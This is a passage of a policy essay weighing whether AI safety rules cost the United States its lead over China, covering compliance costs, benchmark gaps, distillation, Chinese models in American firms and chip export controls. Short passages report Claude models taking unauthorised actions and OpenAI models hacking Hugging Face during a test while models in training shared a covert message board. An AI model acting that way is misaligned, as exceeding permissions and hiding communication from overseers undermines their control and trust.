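Estimates for the European Union's AI Act are much weaker evidence, because the best-known ones are forecasts. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, predicted in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the law would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. It drew on a study for the European Commission that had put the extra cost of compliance at up to 17 percent. Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021), who had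 worked on that study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, and only if the company making them did none of the required work already. Both papers discussed a draft that did not yet contain the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Europe's weakness in AI began before the GDPR and the AI Act. American companies already dominated internet search, social media and cloud computing when the GDPR took effect, and the AI Act became law only in 2024, more than a year after the release of GPT-4. DeepMind's founders built one of the world's best AI laboratories in London and sold it to Google in 2014, before either law existed. Europe clearly had the talent, and a shortage of capital explains the sale better than regulation does. The European record is good evidence that broad rules can discourage new companies, but it can't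 show how good Europe's frontier models would be without them. Krishnan worries that safety rules could turn the United States into "the Brussels of AI", though he says most current proposals don't seem to have that effect yet.

### Safety work that protects a lead

Some safety work makes a product better. Krishnan describes much of it as "good old fashioned engineering", such as stopping a model from making things up or flattering its users. He thinks Western companies are much better at this finishing work, and that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are worse as products than their underlying models would suggest. A hospital or a bank is more likely to buy a model it can rely on. Since companies have a commercial reason to do this work even without rules, its benefits are a better argument for safety research than for safety rules.

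Security protects the US lead over China more directly, by making a model's weights harder to steal. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and Alexander called it the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation. The requirement is still modest, because it sets no minimum standard. Krishnan points out that companies already have a strong incentive to guard weights worth billions of dollars, and he sees little sign that Chinese progress depends on stealing them. Securing weights also doesn't prevent distillation.

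Safety work can also save time by preventing accidents. After its Claude models took unauthorised actions in 2026, Anthropic paused some of its training to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the enclosed environments where it tests models. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features for a time, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). No safety law required these changes. If earlier precautions had prevented the incidents, they would have saved at least some of that time.

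A worse accident could bring much harsher rules. Alexander compares the possible reaction to what happened to aviation after 11 September 2001, and argues that a rule which halves the chance of a catastrophe is probably worth 1 percent of training costs. The same reasoning works for time:

expected time saved = reduction in the chance of an accident × delay that the accident would cause

Suppose a serious accident would lead to restrictions that delay American developers by six months, and a safety rule cuts the yearly chance of such an accident from 10 percent to 5 percent. The rule then prevents an average of nine days of delay a year. If it slows development by 1 percent, it adds less than four. These numbers are illustrative, and if the rule reduced the chance of an accident by just one percentage point, it would cause more delay than it prevented.

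There is already some evidence that accidents change opinions. In the incident Amodei cited in September, OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Investigators then discovered that models in training had for months shared what was in effect a message board. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as they learned of this.

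### Measuring the delay

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and American companies have released frontier models throughout the year, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The law has not stopped development, but it could have delayed a release by a few weeks without outsiders noticing, because they don't know when the company would otherwise have released the model.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology. That evidence will mostly be about danger, since California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly reports on safety incidents from January 2027, but the law doesn't require companies to record how much time they spend on compliance. Comparing states won't do much to show how far the law slows development either, because companies offer the same models across the country.

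AI companies have the records that would show how much safety rules delay their releases. For each model, researchers need the dates on which it finished training, passed its safety tests and went on sale, and the reason for each gap. They also need to know which tests the company would have run without a legal requirement. Embedded evaluators could collect this information and publish averages without revealing any company's secrets. The most useful comparison would be between companies that already published safety frameworks before 2026 and companies that started publishing them only because the law required it. If the second group's releases slowed by a few days compared with the first group's, Alexander's estimate would be about right, while a delay of a month or more per model would show that Krishnan was right.

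## How far ahead the United States is, and what a delay would cost

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured gaps of four to 14 months between American and Chinese models since 2023. A one-month delay would use up a quarter of the shortest gap but only a fourteenth of the longest. Other estimates of the current lead go as low as a couple of weeks. The estimate depends a lot on whether people count chips, test the best models or look at how widely each country uses AI.

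### Compute

The United States' largest advantage is in compute, partly because of export controls. Anthropic cites an analysis of Nvidia's and Huawei's plans, which found that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic also cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its export controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The ratios differ because the first compares two companies' yearly output and the second compares the compute two countries can use.

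There is a similar gap in spending. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these ratios suggest. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls affect a single training run less than a whole AI industry. Even in a country short of chips, a developer can gather enough for one very good model. The shortage matters more when the developer wants to run many experiments at once or serve millions of customers.

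### Months between models

To measure the lead in months, testers compare a Chinese model's release date with that of the first American model that was about as capable. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. On that index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023.

In its own tests in April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. In July it tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By release date, GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall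 and four months behind in hacking.

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from the design of school exams that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. A gain of 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91 percent.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out eight days after that assessment, and opinions about it varied widely. RANE (2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, slightly behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind and probably six. The British and American testing institutes'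 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking.

Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives wrote in November that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their evidence, in a House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report, is that Zhipu's newest model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. An American developer reported this in September, five months after Mythos Preview appeared. That gap is close to six months, so the finding is poor evidence that the lead has collapsed. It is better evidence of danger, because anyone can download Zhipu's model, while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

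### Why the estimates disagree

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks to compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. The open models were four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, because the test's questions may be in the training data.

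CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, the model scored 91.4 percent, compared with 95.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, it scored 41.7, compared with 78.0 for GPT-5.5. The gap is smaller on GPQA Diamond partly because both models score near the maximum, which leaves little room for them to differ.

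ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the AI gap between the United States and China at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent. A 3 percent gap can still represent several months' work if the last few points are the hardest to gain.

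Most rankings also leave out unreleased models. On ExploitBench, a hacking test, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4, GPT-5.5 at 40.7 and Mythos Preview at 57.2. Without Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale, the gap would have been 19 points instead of 36. Chinese companies may also be hiding some of their progress, since Anthropic says they have begun to keep their best models proprietary.

Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and finished ahead of it in a ranking of text answers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Mowshowitz cautions that Kimi K3's benchmark scores came from runs at maximum effort, which typically use far more text, and so more computing, than Fable or Sol use on similar tests. A business might reasonably think that China is ahead if its task is simple, but a hospital with a hard task would still want the American model.

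Six months is a sensible estimate of the US lead in the second half of 2026. It matches CAISI's overall result for GLM-5.2 and Mowshowitz's guess for Kimi K3. It also fits the British institute's estimate, reported by The Decoder, that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

### What keeps Chinese models close

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish Chinese capabilities that come from China's own chips, researchers and data from those that derive from the United States. The latter come through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, training material bought from American firms and the use of American models as research assistants. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it may have a large effect and is relatively easy to reduce.

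In the most specific accusation, Anthropic says that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The House chairs write that federal investigations also found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Anthropic also cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's AI companies depend.

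This is strong evidence that copying happened on a large scale, though Anthropic is a competitor and its account records are not public. It is much weaker evidence of how much the copying helped, because sixteen million exchanges could have taught a model a great deal or only slightly improved skills it already had.

DeepSeek has denied a narrower charge, that its R1 model learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It did so when *Nature* published its paper on R1 in September 2025, but accepted that it had trained the underlying model on web pages, which by then included text written by AI. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the House inquiry politically driven and said it reflected American fear of losing technological dominance. Their criticism does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

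The blogger beren (2026) thinks people have overstated the importance of distillation, which is training a new model on the outputs of frontier models. He grants that these outputs give the new model a very efficient start in learning to reason, but he does not think they are the main source of Chinese progress, or that progress would slow much without them.

China's own engineering offers some support for this. Meituan, best known for delivering food, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on Chinese-made processors. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the model matched those OpenAI and Anthropic had released in February. Distillation could have contributed to its abilities, but it can't explain how Meituan trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on domestic chips.

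Published research also spreads methods across borders. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and developers everywhere have built on it. With open-weight releases, one Chinese company can even start from another's finished model, so a good idea at DeepSeek can soon help its competitors.

### Chinese models in American companies

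The House chairs' report, published on 20 November, is mostly about American businesses adopting Chinese open-weight models. John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee began the investigation in April to find out why businesses were choosing these models. They looked closely at Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

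Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It thinks replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation, in the parts of the House report it reviewed, that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had broken the law.

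The chairs compare the trend to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairs fear that Chinese developers will give AI models away at first, then charge for them once customers depend on them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

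The comparison is only partly convincing. A company can run a downloaded model on American servers, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, since a developer can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes 12 recommendations from the chairs, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

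The chairs' findings don't support the claim that safety rules are driving customers to China. The chairs say customers choose Chinese models for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and that no American open-weight model competes at the price the market wants. Airbnb could have bought a better American model but evidently didn't need one to answer guests' questions, and a longer American lead would not have changed that.

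### The cost of a delay

The effect of a delay on the lead depends on how far Chinese progress relies on copying. Let L be the American lead in months, D the length of an American delay, and k the share of Chinese progress that comes from copying new American advances. While the Americans stand still, China keeps only the part of its progress that it makes by itself:

remaining lead = L − D(1 − k)

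Epoch AI puts the average US lead at seven months. A delay of a month and a half would reduce it to 5.5 months if China copies nothing, or to 6.25 months if half of China's progress depends on copying. The table uses the newer estimate of six months and also includes a five-month delay, the longest that the AI Futures Project expected from a 60-to-90-day waiting period.

| American delay | Lead left if k = 0 | Lead left if k = 0.5 |
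|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 5.25 months |
| 5 months | 1 month | 3.5 months |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured k. The value of k is smaller than the share of Chinese capability that comes from the United States, because a smuggled chip keeps working during an American delay, and so does an American model that a Chinese researcher uses to write code.

A short delay would probably slow China less than the formula implies. A developer six months behind would still have better American models to learn from throughout a six-week delay. k should therefore start low and rise as the delay goes on.

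Anyone who attributes China's success to distillation has to accept a fairly high k in a long delay. In *America First*, mtslive points out the tension between saying that Chinese progress comes from copying American models and saying that China would overtake the United States if those models stopped improving. If the first claim is right, the United States could slow AI worldwide to some extent without a treaty. Anthropic believes both that distillation matters greatly and that a unilateral slowdown is dangerous, an awkward position because the two beliefs are compatible only if China can do a good part of the work on its own.

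American companies could also keep improving their models but delay releasing them. China would then lose its source of new material, and the American lead would grow from L to L + kD. With a six-month lead, a delay of a month and a half and a k of 0.5, the lead would grow to 6.75 months. However, the delay would do little to reduce the danger of losing control of a model inside a company.

### When a few months would matter

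The best argument for guarding every month is recursive self-improvement, because a six-month lead would then contain far more progress than it does today.

There is some evidence that this has begun. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and concluded that it was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

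On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, a six-month lead is seven points. If the whole frontier moved 1.9 times as fast, the same lead would be about 13 points. Mowshowitz makes this point, saying that China is fewer months behind than before "but the months are denser now".

METR's evidence has serious limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Much of the rest concerns tasks with clear right answers. A separate update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that these capabilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But when METR asked models to design new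 AI tests, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Google DeepMind has given a mixed account of its progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. It also said that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. Kavukcuoglu may have meant that AI was helping to keep progress steady as the work got harder, which would make the two statements compatible.

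Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A shortage of compute could still hold progress back. In that case the American advantage in chips might matter more than a few months' difference between models, because it would allow American companies to run many more automated researchers. They could then tolerate some delay before the process took off, but each month of delay would set them back more once it had started.

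Others think deployment will decide which country gains power. Wu (2026) argues in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?* that Chinese companies are offering models cheap and good enough for mass adoption, and that China is not trying to take control of the frontier from the United States. These cheaper models reduce what American companies can charge for better ones. Anthropic considers intelligence the most important part of the competition but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and more widely.

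The evidence on adoption is limited. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, which suggests that Chinese developers have a small share of the market. But revenue doesn't reflect use by companies that download a model for free, as Airbnb and DoorDash did.

Military use is even harder to measure. Anthropic says China's armed forces are already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking, even though those models trail the most advanced ones. It also says a government could deploy a new model's abilities within weeks. That is plausible for hacking, which needs only software, but less so for weapons that soldiers have to test and learn to use.

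Cybersecurity is the clearest case in which a few months have mattered. With Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. They had about five months to fix bugs with it before an open-weight Chinese model reached a similar level. Such a lead helps defenders only if they use it. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House chairs cite. The banks had left weaknesses that the attacker could exploit without the best model in the world.

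Better tests could settle some of this dispute. Evaluators would need to give the same private tasks to American and Chinese models, including unreleased ones, as soon as each finishes training. Embedded evaluators could do this in the United States, but China would have to agree to something similar. Researchers could estimate k by tracking Chinese scores on those tasks when American companies stop releasing better models. Anthropic's pause on general releases is a start, but researchers will learn little from it while its American competitors keep releasing new models. If all of them stopped for longer than their lead over China and Chinese models improved as fast as before, that would mean copying matters very little.

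To measure the effect of delaying deployment, armed forces could instead run exercises in which two equally skilled teams attack and defend the same network, one with the newest model and the other with a model six months older. If the team with the older model won about as often, a few months' delay would do the United States little harm in that kind of conflict. If it nearly always lost, Sacks would be right that every month matters.

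## Whether chip export controls slow China, and who supports them

Export controls can lengthen the US lead over China without speeding up American developers. Many safety advocates, whom critics accuse of helping China, want to keep advanced chips from it. But Jensen Huang and David Sacks, who warn that regulation could make the United States lose its lead, have argued for selling China some of those chips.

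### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls, and a company needs a BIS licence to export a controlled chip to China. Officials may review applications under a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse unless they see an unusually good reason to approve, or case by case, which means they judge each application on its merits.

BIS classifies AI chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

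TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100 carries out about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if the chip's performance density (its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The density test stops manufacturers from avoiding the limit by selling many small, powerful chips.

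The United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make chips. Factories print circuits onto silicon with light. The most advanced circuits need extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and China cannot legally buy. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet machines instead. Most of these are restricted too, but in October 2025 most Chinese buyers could still get one type capable of making AI chips, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. A third set of rules covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Some of these rules also bind foreign companies, because American law covers certain foreign products made with American technology.

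### From the first controls to the H200

- **October 2022.** BIS restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly and so stayed within the limits.
- **October 2023.** BIS replaced the limit on data exchange with the density test, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which ended sales of the A800 and H800. From November it also required licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries.
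- **December 2024.** BIS added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).
- **January 2025.** In its last week, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which limited how many chips most countries could buy and controlled the weights of some closed models. BIS said in May that it would not enforce the new requirements, though Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the older rule on Chinese-owned companies abroad remained in force.
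- **April 2025.** The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It reversed the decision three months later, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Chinese regulators then banned companies from buying the H20.
- **December 2025.** Trump allowed sales of the H200, an improved version of the H100. A month earlier he had refused to let China have Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.
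- **November 2026.** BIS tightened the rules on chips in foreign data centers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the H200 decision into a regulation on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS now reviews a chip case by case if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The old threshold was much lower. The exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Exports of a chip to China also can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers.

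BIS approved far more chips for China than China received. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to House records described in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although both are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to China's military. But the records mark the approved chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

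Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The obstacle was largely Beijing, which required its own import licences. Kessler's office does not seem to have caused the delay, since three people told reporters that he had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (The Information, *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The first approved deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. Each company had to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

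### Smuggling and rented chips

A smuggler can set up or hire a company in a third country, buy chips there as if for local use and send them on to China. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that 140,000 AI chips reached China this way in 2024. Astral Codex Ten names Singapore and Malaysia as the main routes and reports that BIS has only about $50 million a year to spend on the problem. Scott Alexander compares this with the up to $1 billion that Mark Zuckerberg has reportedly offered individual AI researchers.

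The largest known evasion of American restrictions was by Huawei, which through 2024 reportedly got the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make 2.9 million processors as parts for its Ascend AI chips. Huawei was still using that stock long afterwards.

Investigators are looking at Megaspeed, a company that bought Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports that Alice Huang, an associate of Jensen Huang, helped arrange $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after reports about his relationship with her. House Democrats want records that would show whether officials mishandled the investigation, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe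 Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company can rent them in a foreign data center and use them over the internet. BIS said its November rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the controls through "remote computing arrangements", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). The rule requires data centers to check who ultimately owns their customers and requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences.

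### The case for withholding chips

Six days before Trump allowed H200 sales, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made the fullest case for controls in his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). He called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

He starts with the other things AI needs. China added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity generation in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. It produces far more science and engineering graduates, and its manufacturing base is more than twice as large. The United States can do little about any of these. But the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, by Chhabra's account, and companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. China could not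 make up the difference at home because it lacked the chipmaking machines.

Chhabra considers controls on those machines the most durable, because a complete set can produce chips for years, whereas smuggling a chip provides only that chip. He also wants to close off remote access, and notes that Anthropic stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, which reduced its revenue.

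Amodei's version depends more on timing. In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, he argued that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers can move thousands of chips, or even a hundred thousand, but moving millions unnoticed is much harder. If he is right, controls would matter most when AI becomes most powerful. China might steal the weights of such a model, but it would still need many chips to run it at scale.

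Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip export controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors and leave more chips for companies like itself. The evidence for the figures on electricity and machines does not depend on Anthropic.

### The projections for 2026

The Institute for Progress estimated how much AI compute each country would add in 2026 under different policies. It measured chips in units of the B300, Nvidia's best chip at the time. It expected American companies to make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, with three quarters staying in the United States if China bought none, and Chinese companies to make the equivalent of 167,000. Without exports or smuggling, the American advantage would be:

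(0.75 × 6,890,000) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

If China smuggled in 4 percent of American production, as it seems to have done in 2024, it would gain another 276,000 and the advantage would fall below 12. The remaining scenarios involve the B30A, a version of the B300 with half the performance and about half the price.

| Policy in 2026 | US advantage in added compute |
|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 times |
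| No exports, smuggling continues | 11.2 to 11.7 times |
| China buys 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3 to 4.0 times |
| China buys 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7 to 2.4 times |

The lower figures assume that factories could not expand, so every chip sold to China would mean one fewer for other buyers. In the most extreme case, if every American chip designer sold to China, China would add slightly more compute than the United States.

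Trump never approved the B30A. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that unlimited H200 sales would leave the US with an advantage of 1.2 to 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and how well developers used a faster kind of arithmetic that only newer chips support.

The approvals of 2026 fall between a ban and unlimited sales. An H200 has about a quarter of a B300's total processing performance (TPP), so 879,000 of them provide about as much processing power as 230,000 B300s. If all of them had arrived and smuggling had continued, the American advantage would have fallen from about 12 times to about 8. The 3.4 million chips companies requested would have reduced it to about 4. Since few arrived, the result for 2026 is probably closer to the smuggling scenario.

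This supports the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) point, made soon after the H200 decision, that the number of chips matters more than which chip model the government allows. Developers can connect many weaker chips to do the work of fewer strong ones. Compute advantages also grow, because more chips lead to better products, whose revenue pays for more research.

### How much Huawei can make

How much China would lose without American chips depends on how many Huawei can make. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) carried a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make more than three times as many AI chips, but still estimated that it would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, the figure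 Anthropic cites.

Epoch AI also expects Huawei's output to be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, and identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main constraint. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. As Chinese memory production grows, the weakness of Huawei's processors will become the bigger problem, and Epoch expects them to remain three to four years behind through 2030.

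In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The Institute for Progress had not expected a Huawei chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027, but one could now do so early that year. It would be of limited use if the factories couldn't make enough of it.

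### The case for selling chips

Huang argues that the United States should want Chinese developers to depend on American technology. Developers program Nvidia chips with the company's CUDA software, and switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that work. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, they make CUDA more useful to everyone, and Washington can still threaten to cut off their access. If they move to Huawei, they will fix the faults in its software and help fund its next chips.

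Huawei could then sell that improved system abroad. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei was already exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets. A country that builds its data centers around Huawei chips may choose Chinese models that run well on them, so the United States could lose the global market the White House hopes to win.

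Sacks made a similar argument when the administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025. He said it would be a mistake to hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete there with a less capable chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip and saying he wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

The other argument against the controls is that they reduce Nvidia's revenue, part of which pays for designing better chips. China provided 26 percent of that revenue before the 2022 controls. The argument was stronger when Nvidia had chips to spare. Now that customers elsewhere want every chip it can make, a sale to China mostly replaces another sale and adds little to its research budget.

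More fundamentally, Beijing doesn't want Chinese companies to depend on American chips and is unlikely to let them. Chhabra told the Senate that the only addiction the Chinese Communist Party accepts is other countries' addiction to Chinese technology. Events in 2025 and 2026 support him, as Chinese regulators banned the H20 after Washington allowed it and admitted only a few H200s.

### Whether controls make China more efficient and self-sufficient

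In May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure and said they had given Chinese chipmakers more energy and government support. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Another Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, puts Chinese companies' deliveries at 1.65 million AI chips. Nvidia would surely have won some of those orders if it had been free to sell.

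It does not follow that sales now would hold Huawei back much. Let s be the share of American chips sold to China that merely replace Chinese ones:

compute China gains = compute sold × (1 − s)

If s is 1, sales leave China's total unchanged and take customers from Huawei, while if s is 0, they add to the total and take nothing from Huawei. As long as Huawei can't fill its orders, s is close to 0, because a Chinese company that buys an H200 leaves a Huawei chip for the next company in the queue. It would rise if Huawei had unsold chips. Huawei is limited at present by memory and machines, not by money, so controls on equipment do more to restrain it than sales of Nvidia chips would.

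China also wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. Alexander thinks it is naive to expect sales to change this, because China has repeatedly bought foreign technology and then made its own version. The controls probably made companies like Alibaba and Tencent more willing to buy Huawei's chips, but Beijing was already pushing them to do so.

The main evidence for the claim about efficiency is DeepSeek, which built a strong model cheaply in 2024 using H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule and could legally sell to China until late 2023. DeepSeek is therefore poor evidence of how a company copes when the controls work. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

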